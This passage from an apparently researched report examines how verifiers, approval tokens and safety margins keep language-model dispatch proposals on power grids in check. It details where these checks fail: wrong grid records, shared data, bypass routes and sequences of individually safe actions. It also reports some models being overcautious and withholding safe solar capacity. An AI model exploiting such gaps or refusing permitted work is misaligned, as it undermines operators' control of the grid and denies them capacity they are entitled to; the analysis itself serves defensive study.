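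NESO trained the whole control room on the new platform and asked engineers to use it first for these units. This was sensible, because a tool that engineers can ignore produces little evidence about how well it works. But the request also put some pressure on them to accept the tool's choices, which would be a bigger concern with a language model.

Part of the motive was fairness, because battery owners had complained about high "skip rates", meaning the control room often passed over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one. NESO's Bukhsh told Utility Week that the new optimizer had taken out the "human element", and that NESO would publish it so that outsiders could run it and check the results. NESO still lists several reasons for skips, including technical limits and the management of operational risk, so the human element hasn't gone completely. Publication is a good form of outside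 review, but it works much better for an optimizer than for a rented language model, because even if the vendor released the model, a battery owner couldn't work out from it whether a particular decision was fair.

### Parallel running and the retirement of old systems

In January 2026 NESO moved on to the National Dispatch Optimiser, which covers the whole country and is meant to replace the older algorithm. It produces advice every five minutes on energy and on the reserves that correct frequency, taking account of grid constraints. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* reports a plan to run it in parallel with the old optimizers for about three months. That would produce roughly 26,000 sets of advice, but successive sets are so similar that they count as far fewer independent trials.

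The parallel run was still under way in March, according to NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026). NESO had postponed a further function, optimization within a constrained part of the grid, until it had finished observing the new optimizer and stabilized the surrounding software. NESO (2025) had described that function as creating instructions in bulk and dispatching them automatically. The delay suggests that NESO was treating the parallel run as a real test.

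NESO's work on battery data is an even better example of staged testing. Its software used a rule of thumb to estimate how long a battery could keep delivering power. NESO wanted to replace this with owners' reports of how much energy their batteries could still deliver or absorb. Before changing the live system, NESO collected two days of operating data for 19 units from eight organizations and tested the optimizer on that data offline.

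The test showed that the reported figures overstated the available energy because they included energy that owners had already promised for other services. For example, a battery holding 50 MWh, with 20 MWh contracted for frequency control, has only 30 MWh available for dispatch. NESO changed the method to protect the contracted energy. It then planned another two-day collection and a trial in which a smaller group of owners would send data in real time to a separate platform. Two days was enough to find a mistake in how the data was defined, so an early trial is worthwhile even when it is far too short to show that a system is safe or to estimate how often rare failures occur.

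The final switch from an old system to a new one has its own risks. For the software that carries instructions to power plants, NESO scheduled separate tests with software suppliers and market participants, followed by a dress rehearsal. For one reserve service, it planned a six-hour overlap between the old product and its successor, during which a provider could declare itself available for only one of them. NESO's *First stages of Open Balancing Platform go live* gave a target of replacing the old systems by 2027. In March 2026, more than two years after that first launch, the old balancing system was still handling scheduling and communication with plants.

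NESO decided when each stage was ready. Ofgem supervises the company through its license but doesn't certify dispatch software, so NESO needed evidence that would convince its own engineers and, less formally, the market. Convincing them would be harder with a language model. NESO could compare two optimizers because both produced megawatts and costs, but a model that proposes switching might have no older tool to compare it with, only the decisions of engineers who sometimes disagree.

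### Language models in control rooms in 2026

Language models have not advanced nearly as far. In the best-documented projects, they answer questions, prepare analysis or suggest actions, but none sends commands to the grid.

CAISO has probably gone furthest. As a reliability coordinator, it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment every day. The fullest account of its system is *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), a report on a July 2026 panel at a meeting of the engineering society IEEE. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, so the article is partly marketing.

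Each night, one agent reviews the next day's requests, compares them with past outages and flags anything unusual. It covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. Staff spend around 40 hours on each day's outages, or roughly three and a half minutes per new request. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. People make the decisions, so by the usual classification this is decision support, although OATI calls some of the agents "autonomous".

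Khuhro gives figures for speed but not for missed problems. When the audience asked how to test for events a model misses, the panel recommended comparing the model with conventional methods, validating each use separately and keeping people involved. Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers start to look mainly at the requests the agent has flagged. CAISO could measure this by planting known errors in a sample of requests and counting how many the agent and the reviewers each catch.

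Outage review helps determine which equipment the grid model shows as in service, although it isn't dispatch itself. If an agent let a wrong outage record through, a verifier could misjudge another agent's proposals, much as unrecorded outages caused MISO's state estimator to fail in 2003.

The other projects on the panel were further from daily use. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) presented a design in which agents look up grid data in a standard format, call conventional power-flow programs, and rerun the contingency analysis as a simple verifier of any action they recommend. Its researchers had found that language models invent categories of data and sometimes write queries in the wrong language.

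The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization whose members include many utilities, has a demonstration program called aLLarMa. An operator can ask it, for example, which alarms keep switching on and off, and it returns a table and a language model's explanation. The version that EPRI (2026) presented in March also suggests basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the model and believes this eliminates hallucinations. The separation should help prevent invented readings in the table, but the explanation and suggested actions could still be wrong even when the readings are correct.

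The eGridGPT project also includes an alarm tool, which Choi (2026) describes in *Control Room of the Future*. The US Department of Energy funds the tool, which runs on a utility's own computers and serves only to advise operators. Choi also lists obstacles to adoption, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training, utilities' refusal to use the cloud, and the question of whether AI follows NERC certification. Running locally limits the choice of model, because the strongest ones are available only through their developers' services or partners.

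GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, is closer to dispatch. One of its agents schedules generation, and another simulates hurricane damage to the grid and the spread of outages. Language models coordinate the work and suggest strategies, while conventional programs produce the numbers. *GridMind* reports consistently correct results on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. This is offline study, the first stage of the approval path. Newer models have since replaced those two, but even a better model would still need replay and shadow operation on a real grid.

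GridMind is part of a wider effort under the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. Larson reports that the mission also funds tools to speed up the studies that new plants need before they can connect. These studies can take months, which gives engineers time to find an agent's mistakes, so they would be a good place to gain experience before using similar agents in real time.

Grid operators' statements are more cautious than the laboratories'. The machine-learning tools that ERCOT listed as in use in August 2025 forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and detect anomalies in market prices. In its paper, ERCOT described language models as promising support tools but considered their reliability in critical applications limited, partly because their output is probabilistic. Models have improved a great deal since then, which somewhat weakens ERCOT's objection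 to using them to answer questions, but weakens it much less for irreversible actions.

### New York asks utilities what they use

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies for it. The commission began with an inventory because it didn't know how widely utilities were using AI. The order starts an inquiry that has no findings yet on whether utilities' controls work, though Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

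The commission plans to judge the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Its concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittleness. The known uses of AI in the state mostly have little to do with dispatch. For example, Consolidated Edison mentions using it for customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data for vegetation management.

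New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and specify whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The distinction is necessary because the order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward human-defined objectives. Read literally, that could include a conventional dispatch optimizer. Asking whether each system answers questions, proposes actions or acts would be at least as useful, since a generative model that drafts customer letters is much less dangerous than a simple program that opens breakers.

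Some utilities are reluctant to give such details voluntarily. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, announced in September 2026 that it would use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to tell Utility Dive which ones. An order like New York's would require a utility to tell at least the regulator.

The first inventories were due in mid-November, so the commission has had little time to assess them. They may also omit dispatch almost entirely, because the New York Independent System Operator dispatches the state's power plants and answers mainly to FERC. FERC has not ordered a similar inventory.

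## How a verifier around a language model works and what it guarantees

The language models now in control rooms don't send commands, so people can do the checking. If a language model proposed dispatch actions every few minutes, a verifier would have to do much of the checking instead. Several researchers built verifiers in 2025 and 2026, mostly for small simulated grids. The design comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes an accurate grid model, and most of the difficulty is in getting one.

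### From proposal to release

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a fairly minimal version of the design. The language model proposes one action at a time in a fixed format. The action can be to set a power plant to a given output, open a line, disconnect a stated fraction of the load at one bus (a point where lines, plants and customers connect), or do nothing. The model has no credentials for the control system, so it can act only through the verifier.

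Software then checks that the plant exists, the number is within range, and no field is missing. This stops a command to open a line that doesn't exist, but it can't stop a plausible mistake. If a plant can produce anything from 20 to 400 MW and the model writes 40 instead of 400, the command still passes.

The software also has to check whether the model may request an action and whether a person must approve it. In the control-room assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid, the software suspends any proposed action that has side effects and issues a single-use approval token. The token is tied to the user, the session, the tool and the exact arguments, so an operator's approval of one action can't authorize a different one. In tests that switched off one control at a time, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through when the format check was off. All the checks together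 take 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

Their token stays valid for 300 seconds by default, the length of a dispatch interval. An action that was safe when the verifier tested it may no longer be safe when the operator approves it four minutes later. A dispatch verifier should therefore repeat its test at approval, using the latest state estimate.

Next comes the physical test, in which a grid model predicts what the action would do. TwinGridShield uses the "DC" approximation of power flow, which despite its name describes an alternating-current grid. It ignores losses and differences in voltage level, which leaves a linear system:

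$$p=A^{\top}BA\,\theta,\qquad f=BA\,\theta .$$

Here $p$ lists the net power entering the grid at each bus, production minus consumption, and $f$ lists the flow on each line. The vector $\theta$ lists the voltage angle at each bus, which measures how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. The matrix $A$ describes how the grid is connected, using one row per line, with a 1 at the bus where the line starts and a −1 where it ends. The diagonal matrix $B$ contains the line susceptances, which measure how much power a line carries for a given difference in angle. The proposed action changes $p$ (or $A$ and $B$, if it opens a line). The software solves the left equation for $\theta$ and substitutes it into the right one to get the flows.

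The verifier then compares the prediction with a safe set $S$. In TwinGridShield, a state is in $S$ if the grid is in one piece, every line is within its rating, every plant is within its limits, and the load shed is within a fixed budget, with a separate budget for critical customers. The release rule is

$$\text{release}(\hat x,u)=\mathbf 1[u\text{ is well formed}]\cdot\mathbf 1[h(\hat x,u)\in S].$$

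$\hat x$ is the estimated state of the grid, $u$ is the proposed action, and $h(\hat x,u)$ is the state the grid model predicts after that action. Each $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so the product is 1 only when both statements are true.

If the result is 1, the command goes to the control system. If it is 0, the command is not sent, and a human operator receives a list of the limits it would have broken. The list is more useful than a bare refusal because an operator who sees that one line would reach 118% of its rating can look for a smaller version of the same action.

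### A transfer over two lines

Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect a power plant to a city. The model proposes to send 150 MW. Both lines have the same susceptance $b$ and the same angle difference, so each carries $b(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, which is half the total, or 75 MW. This is within the rating, so a verifier that checks only the state right after the action would release the command.

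The N-1 test repeats the calculation with one line missing. $A$ now has a single row, and the remaining line carries all 150 MW, 50% more than its rating. To catch this overload, the verifier must apply the release rule to every contingency on its list as well as to the intact grid. TwinGridShield's published rule covers only the intact grid, so it would release the 150 MW transfer. That is acceptable in a research prototype but not in a dispatch verifier, because N-1 security is the central rule of grid operation.

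A transfer of 95 MW passes both tests. Each line carries 47.5 MW in normal operation, and after an outage the remaining line carries 95 MW against a rating of 100 MW. But suppose the rating in the database is wrong, perhaps because nobody updated it after an inspection, and the line can carry only 80 MW. Then the transfer is unsafe, even though the software checked it correctly. Nobody would notice the mistake until one line failed and the other was overloaded by 19%, because the normal load of 47.5 MW is far below even the true rating.

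### What the TwinGridShield experiments found

Rafy tested the design on the IEEE 14-bus system, a textbook grid with five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). It has no branch ratings suitable for this experiment, so Rafy set each branch's rating at 35% above its normal flow or at 25 MW, whichever was higher. Each of 1,000 trials started from a random level of demand and tested a single action.

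A random generator, not a language model, picked the proposals. In 500 trials that represented a model under attack, Rafy set the generator to choose an unsafe action with a probability of 84%, drawn from the eight most severe ones available. In the other 500 trials, the probability was 6%. The generator produced 421 unsafe proposals in the attack trials, but this count reflects its settings and doesn't estimate how often a real language model would propose unsafe actions.

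Without a check, all 421 unsafe actions would have gone ahead. The format check stopped none of them, because every one was well formed, and a filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 through. The full verifier let none through, and it didn't block any safe action. Across all 1,000 trials it rejected 461 proposals: 330 would have overloaded a branch, 66 would have split the grid, and 65 would have shed too much load. A typical decision took 0.18 milliseconds.

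Rafy reports zero unsafe releases, but labelled actions as safe or unsafe using the same power-flow model, grid state, ratings and limits as the verifier. An action therefore counted as unsafe exactly when $h(\hat x,u)$ was outside $S$, which is also exactly when the release rule gives 0. The verifier could release an unsafe action only if the code had a bug. The test was worth running because it could have exposed such a bug, and Rafy describes the result as showing that the software conforms to its own rule. More trials of the same kind would not test safety on a real grid.

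Rafy's other experiment, which directly tests model mismatch, is more informative. The verifier kept its original model, while Rafy altered the grid that determined whether an action was really unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the verifier approved.

| Size of the error | Random errors in the load at each bus | True ratings lower than in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
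| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads did less harm because some were too high and others too low, so they partly canceled out in the flow on each line. The rating errors all made lines appear able to carry more than they safely could. An error of 20% on every line at once is a harsh assumption, but smaller errors of this type are plausible. A line can carry less on a hot, still day, so ratings that assume cooler weather would be too high across a whole region.

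The 30% figure may understate the problem because Rafy left out trials in which the altered grid was already beyond a limit before any action (159 of 1,000 at the 20% rating error). In a real control room, the verifier's model would show these overloaded grids as healthy.

The share of unsafe actions that get past the verifier also depends on the kind of mistakes the language model makes. If a line's rating is wrong, the verifier misses only overloads that fall between the true limit and the recorded one. It still catches a proposal that doubles the flow on the line, but it misses one that overloads the line slightly. A better language model would make fewer unsafe proposals, but the remaining ones would probably be closer to the limits, so the verifier might catch a smaller share of them. An applicant therefore can't assume that a percentage measured with a random generator or an older model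 applies to a new model.

### What other systems check

Other research systems also put a check between a language model and the grid, but these checks vary widely. One useful way to compare them is by how they handle an instruction that mistakenly says 40 MW instead of 400 MW. TwinGridShield would reject the instruction if the missing 360 MW led to an overload or pushed another plant beyond its limits. It would approve the instruction if other plants could safely cover the shortfall at a higher price.

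Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, built a system in which one language model plans a series of actions, such as switching lines, placing batteries or cutting load. The software tries the plan on a copy of the grid and looks for overloads, disconnected buses and voltages out of range. It can test voltages because it solves the full alternating-current (AC) equations for every bus $i$:

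$$P_i=V_i\sum_j V_j\,[\,g_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)+b_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\,],$$

$$Q_i=V_i\sum_j V_j\,[\,g_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)-b_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)\,].$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the active and reactive power entering at bus $i$, $V_i$ is the voltage level there, and $g_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ describe the electrical properties of the equipment between buses $i$ and $j$. If every voltage is at its nominal value, resistance is negligible and the angle differences are small, the equation for $P_i$ reduces to the DC approximation. This approximation omits the equation for $Q_i$, so it cannot detect voltage problems.

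If a plan doesn't improve matters, Grid-Agent restores its simulated copy of the grid to its earlier state and the language model tries again. Zhang and colleagues tested six language models, all from 2025. Four resolved every test scenario this way, and the weakest resolved 44%. The real grid can't be rolled back like this, so the check must be finished before a plan reaches it. Grid-Agent would catch the 40 MW mistake in the same cases as TwinGridShield, and also if the mistake caused a voltage problem. Zhang and colleagues don't describe an N-1 test.

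Feedback from a power-flow program also improves the proposals. The agent that Rojas and colleagues tested could simulate each action and correct its plan, and it fully resolved 17 of the 39 contingencies. When they had a language model propose a repair in a single step, it fully resolved only three.

PowerDAG doesn't check the grid at all. Badmus and Pandey (2026), in *PowerDAG*, wanted to prevent a quieter kind of failure, in which an agent skips a step and a program then returns a normal-looking result for the wrong grid. For example, the agent might check voltages before anyone has solved the power flow. PowerDAG holds a list of prerequisites for each tool and blocks a call if

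$$N_{\text{required}}\not\subseteq N_{\text{done}},$$

that is, if some required tool is missing from the set of tools that have already run. With GPT-5.5, the system completed 98.0% of 150 analysis tasks on local distribution grids, compared with 77.3% for a basic agent that had neither the prerequisite rules nor worked examples.

This would be useful for an agent that prepares studies, but it wouldn't stop the 40 MW mistake, because every step could have run in the right order. The rule also leaves 14 of the 108 tools unchecked, because only 94 have prerequisites on the list. As written, it checks only whether a tool has run at some point. If an agent solves the power flow, changes the grid, and then checks voltages, the solver is already in $N_{\text{done}}$, so the rule would accept results from before the change.

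*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) checks the most, but it relies partly on machine learning. The paper simulates a rural distribution grid run by a chain of three AI programs. One forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and a small language model with 0.83 million parameters sets batteries and limits solar and wind output. A separate neural network compares all their outputs with measurements and a linear model of the grid. It replaces suspicious values, queries the language model again, and if necessary replaces the action with the closest one that keeps voltages within limits.

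In the worst case without GridAnchor, the dispatcher got a unit or scale wrong, much like writing 40 for 400, and the highest voltage reached 106.7% of nominal, above the 105% limit. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage in the same step was 104.3%, and no voltage went out of range over 16 simulated test days. The system takes about 9 milliseconds per step.

But a plain safety filter, which corrected every action with the same equations and didn't try to detect errors, was just as safe. It wasted more renewable energy, 50.0 MWh compared with GridAnchor's 32.7 MWh. Conventional bad-data tests combined with the same repair step nearly matched GridAnchor on both safety and wasted energy. A regulator would probably prefer one of these simpler versions, because engineers can inspect every rule in them. GridAnchor also missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with one another. Frozen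 data, like the data that misled TenneT's controller in 2019, is therefore a weak point even for a checker with access to the measurements.

### The guarantee and its three conditions

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the safe set, provided that three conditions hold:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the verifier.
2. The equipment carries out only commands that the verifier has released.
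3. The grid model exactly predicts every quantity that the safe set uses.

The verifier releases a command only if the predicted state is in $S$. If the prediction is exact, the real state is in $S$ too. This guarantee holds for every command the language model proposes, because none can bypass the verifier.

An operator can meet the conditions on routing and execution with ordinary engineering, such as keeping the model's software on a separate network segment and giving only the verifier the right to issue commands. An auditor can test this by trying to send a command that bypasses the verifier. The theorem also requires exact prediction, which no grid model achieves. It does not cover nearly exact predictions, so an operator who wants a guarantee for a real grid has to allow for prediction error explicitly.

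### Safety margins

Suppose engineers can show that the true flow on line $\ell$ never exceeds the predicted flow by more than $\varepsilon$, and that its true rating is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the recorded rating $F_\ell$. Then the verifier can require

$$|\hat f_\ell|+\varepsilon\le(1-\delta)F_\ell,$$

where $\hat f_\ell$ is the predicted flow. Any action that passes will keep the true flow within the true rating. In the two-line example, $\delta=0.2$ lowers the usable rating to 80 MW, so the verifier rejects the 95 MW transfer.

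The drawback is that it rejects the transfer even if the 100 MW rating is correct. The city then gets 20 MW less from the distant plant than it safely could. If local power costs $30 per MWh more, the margin costs $600 an hour.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this trade-off on a simulated distribution grid with 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage. A margin of 0.5% of nominal voltage made the verifier reject 51% of the safe requests, and a margin of 1% made it reject all of them. These figures are so high because Xia chose safe requests within 1% of the limit. Far from the limits, a margin rejects almost no safe requests. But an economic optimizer loads lines to their limits whenever cheap power has to cross a bottleneck to reach customers, so requests near a limit are common when dispatch is most difficult.

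It is also easy to set the margin too low. Bahi and Masrur first calculated theirs from cases with good voltage estimates, and it covered the actual error in only a third of the steps where GridAnchor had to repair an action. This is probably because a verifier intervenes mostly when something has already gone wrong, and the estimates are worse at those times. When they measured the errors at the repaired steps instead, the margin became almost four times as large and covered 95.6% of the repairs on the test days. An operator should likewise derive margins from disturbed conditions, even though ordinary days provide far more data.

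### When the model and the verifier share their data

A margin protects against small errors but not reliably against a wrong record, which can produce an error of almost any size and cause both the language model and the verifier to give wrong results.

Xia tested how several ordinary mistakes in utility records affected a verifier that used a full AC power flow and the standard statistical tests for bad data. When the records were right, the verifier approved 3% of unsafe requests. This rose to 42% when one solar installation was on a different phase from the one in the records (most grids have three phases, each with its own voltage), and to 24% when a line's impedance was 60% higher than recorded. The bad-data tests worked well for larger errors, such as a wrong switch position. In that case the verifier approved nothing unsafe, but it also rejected every safe request and would have kept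 doing so until someone corrected the record.

Xia's remedy is to take readings from customers' smart meters, which neither the language model's estimate nor the verifier's ordinary check uses. At each selected meter $j$, the verifier requires

$$y_j+\Delta\hat v_j(u)\le V_{\max},$$

where $y_j$ is the measured voltage, $\Delta\hat v_j(u)$ is the rise that the grid model predicts from the action, and $V_{\max}$ is the limit. The grid model now has to predict only the change, since the starting level comes from the meter. The true voltage can exceed the limit only by the meter's error plus the error in the predicted change.

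This doesn't help if the predicted change is wrong, so Xia's verifier also applies a quarter or half of the action and compares the real response with the prediction. A power plant could do something similar by moving part of the way to its new target, but a circuit breaker can't because it is either open or closed.

With four meters and the partial trial, the share of unsafe requests approved fell from 42% to 12% when the phase was wrong and from 24% to 10% when the impedance was wrong. They also stopped most unsafe approvals when someone had falsified the solar data. But the verifier rejected 22% of the safe requests near the limit, up from 3%. The wrong phase remained the hardest case because the records that put the solar installation on the wrong phase also mislabeled the meters, so the readings weren't completely independent of those records.

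Independent meters would not have made the 95 MW transfer in the two-line example safe. They can confirm that the line carries 47.5 MW, but not how much it can safely carry. The operator needs a separate check on the line's rating, such as a sensor that measures the conductor's temperature or sag.

Xia also ran the experiment with three Claude models proposing the actions. The models had access to the smart meters and checked them in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to. Among 23 unsafe requests with phase errors, a simple script that trusted the state estimate caused 13 violations. Haiku 5.5 caused four, Sonnet 5.5 one and Opus 5.5 none. Good language models can therefore add some protection of their own, but these models were also overcautious and allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power that was safe.

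In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the verifier as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were actions that the verifier had wrongly approved. Once a model calls the verifier reliably, further improvement has to come from the verifier's data and equations. Compulsory checks are still useful, because a model may stop calling the verifier after an update or when a document contains a misleading sentence, and the requirement reduced the amount of safe solar power by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

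### Voltage and fast dynamics

An operator can extend the verifier's test to voltage by using the AC equations, as Grid-Agent does, and adding voltage limits to the safe set. These equations are nonlinear, so the software solves them by repeated approximation and sometimes finds no solution. The verifier should reject the proposal when this happens, because failure to find a solution can mean the grid is close to collapse.

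Even an AC power flow can miss a chain of disconnections like the one in Spain in 2025. Predicting such a chain takes a dynamic simulation, and running one for every contingency and every proposal would probably be too slow for five-minute dispatch. A common alternative is to run dynamic studies in advance and turn the results into simple limits, such as a maximum total flow across a group of lines. The verifier can test these limits instantly, but they are valid only for conditions similar to those studied.

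### Sequences of safe actions

A verifier that judges one action at a time can approve two actions that are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose the example had a third identical line, with 95 MW flowing to the city. The operator could safely open any one of the three lines for maintenance, because either of the remaining two could carry the full 95 MW if the other failed. But if the operator opened two, the city would depend on a single line.

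This could easily happen, because a state estimator like PJM's typically produces a new solution every minute. If a second request arrives within that minute, the verifier may test it against a model in which all three lines are still in service, and approve it. As a simple fix, the verifier should add each released action to its model immediately, without waiting for measurements to confirm it.

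A series of actions that are each safe at the time but eventually leave no safe option is harder to prevent. Suppose a model shuts down a local plant on a mild afternoon because distant power is cheaper. Every state that afternoon passes the N-1 test. By evening, demand has risen, the lines are full, and the local plant needs four hours to restart. To prevent this, the verifier has to check whether the grid can still be operated safely from the predicted state under the demand expected later, which is a planning problem rather than a single calculation.

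Computer scientists have studied the general version of this problem as reachability. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield that lists the permitted actions for each state, always including a command to halt. Halting is usually harmless for an agent that edits files, but it can be dangerous on a grid, where demand continues to change after the software has stopped.

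### When nothing happens

A verifier that runs only when an action is proposed would have been idle in FirstEnergy's control room for most of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. TwinGridShield partly addresses this problem by treating "do nothing" as an action and testing whether the present state is safe. If it isn't, the system gives the operator a list of the violated limits. An operator could run this test on a timer, whether or not the language model has proposed anything. With N-1 cases included, the test would amount to the contingency analysis that control rooms already run. Its alarms should reach the dispatcher without passing through the language model.

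The release rule can itself also cause inaction. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW is carrying 130 MW, and the best available action would reduce this to 110 MW. The result is still outside the safe set, so the verifier rejects the action and the line stays at 130 MW. This is a serious flaw in an emergency, when several partial steps may be the only way back to safety. Many of the cases that Rojas and colleagues' agent improved but didn't fully resolve would have had the same problem.

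Grid-Agent's test for progress suggests a second rule for when the grid is already outside the safe set. The verifier could then release an action that reduces at least one violation and makes none worse. The guarantee would be weaker, covering only that the action doesn't make the situation worse. Somebody also has to decide when this emergency rule applies, and basing that decision on measured violations would be safer than basing it on the language model's description of the situation.

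### How much time the checks take

Computing time isn't the main obstacle for most of these checks. Xia's comparison of meter readings with the limit takes 0.2 milliseconds, and recalculating the state estimate with the new readings takes 0.18 seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the fastest language model needed almost six seconds to resolve a case, and the larger ones needed more than 16.

Getting independent data takes much longer. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, which could use up most of a five-minute dispatch interval. Transmission grids have faster meters, but an operator would need to reserve some of them for the verifier or install new ones. On a large grid, running a new N-1 study for each proposal would also take time. Testing only the contingencies near the proposed action would be quicker but could miss a critical one.

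A sensible verifier would run the fast tests first and the slow ones only on proposals that pass. Xia suggests using the meter readings only for requests with a small predicted margin, since that check almost never rejects requests with larger margins. If the tests don't finish in time, the verifier has to reject the proposal, and the previous dispatch stays in force. That is usually tolerable for one interval, but it may not be during a fast-moving disturbance, when dispatchers would have to fall back on their conventional tools.

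## How much testing would show that the system is safe enough

No grid model is exact, so a verifier will sometimes release an unsafe action. How often this happens depends on how many unsafe actions the language model proposes and what share of them the verifier misses. Researchers published many tests of language models on grid work in 2026, but the tests used simulated grids or stored records, not live dispatch. They are useful for learning what the models get wrong, but far too small to show that a dispatch system is safe.

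### What language models scored on grid tasks

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the harder tasks. An agent had to find the 20 most damaging double outages on a simulated 39-bus grid, but could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, while a simple script that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. Picking pairs at random found 8%, and three smaller models did about the same or worse.

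The models failed in different ways. Mistral-Nemo stopped after 28 simulations on average. Command-R found some severe cases but usually didn't submit a report. GPT-5.5 followed the procedure perfectly but chose the wrong pairs to simulate, a failure that a supervisor would find harder to notice. None of the models used the redispatch tool for reducing the overloads.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 types of task, from fault currents to battery scheduling, on networks of only a few buses. On newly generated cases, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 gave a workable answer to all 41 and a perfect one to 40, and Cursor's agent with Composer 2.5 got all 41 perfect. Cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1. Their mistakes included a fault current a thousand times too small and schedules that took batteries beyond their charge limits. GLM-4.6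 scored 0.78 with one agent program and 0.44 with another, so a test result applies to the model together with the software around it, not just the model.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) studies wildfire shutoffs, in which a utility turns off lines that might start a fire. Turning off a few more lines can sometimes relieve the rest of the grid. Chehade and Zhu trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, on solved examples from a simulated 118-bus grid. Before training, the AC power-flow program found no solution for the model's plan in half of the scenarios. Training cut this to less than 10%, although some plans still had poor voltages. A small conventional neural network failed even less often, but a few of its plans were very expensive.

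Grid size matters less when a test measures how well a system reads rules. *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks dispatch operations against written regulations. Tests used simulated data and operating records from the Guangdong grid in China. The system averaged 90% accuracy across several countries' regulations and reached 93% on the Italian Grid Code. This average combines two kinds of error, and approving a forbidden operation is much worse than rejecting a permitted one. At one check every five minutes, 90% accuracy means about 10,500 wrong judgments a year.

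Newer models have taken easier versions of two of these tests. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) describes a set of 519 tasks, including some adapted from PowerAgentBench-SS and the Power Systems Agent Benchmark. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol got all the adapted tasks right, but the adaptation replaced the double-outage search with 15 questions about single outages. Nobody seems to have published results for models of this generation on the original search or on the wildfire and Guangdong tests.

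Grid size still made a big difference in the full set of 519 tasks. Codex failed 4 of the 410 tasks on grids of up to 2,000 buses (1%) and 19 of the 109 on larger ones (17%). Real planning models can have tens of thousands of buses. Huang and colleagues' own product, Grid Studio, failed only 3 of the 519 tasks. However, whenever a benchmark needed a study that Grid Studio couldn't run, they extended its tools and reran the benchmark. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but the result is weak evidence of how Grid Studio would handle a study nobody had prepared it for.

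Access to a solver seems to matter more than the choice of model. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested seven models on 150 multiple-choice questions about an 8-bus local grid. The models scored 41% to 49% on their own and 97% to 100% with a solver. In seven of the eight remaining errors, the model misread a correct result, for example by confusing the power that solar panels delivered with the power they had to hold back. A verifier would catch such a misreading only if it led to an action that broke a limit.

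Diagnosis from scattered records is harder. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on 300 questions about synthetic equipment records. The models had five minutes per question, the length of a dispatch interval. The best model scored 74.2%.

Some published tests are of little use to a regulator. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed typical grid studies, but it includes no systematic repeat runs. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues scored a small Llama model partly by how closely its answers resembled reference texts. That kind of measure can score "open line 12" almost as highly as "open line 21" when the reference text says "open line 21".

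### What a flawless record proves

Suppose a system makes an unsafe decision with probability $p$ in each interval, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ flawless intervals is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With any higher failure rate, a flawless record this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

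Five-minute dispatch has 105,120 intervals a year. The table applies the bound to several records with no failures. In one of them, from *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 successfully repaired a faulty simulation model of a solar plant in all ten attempts.

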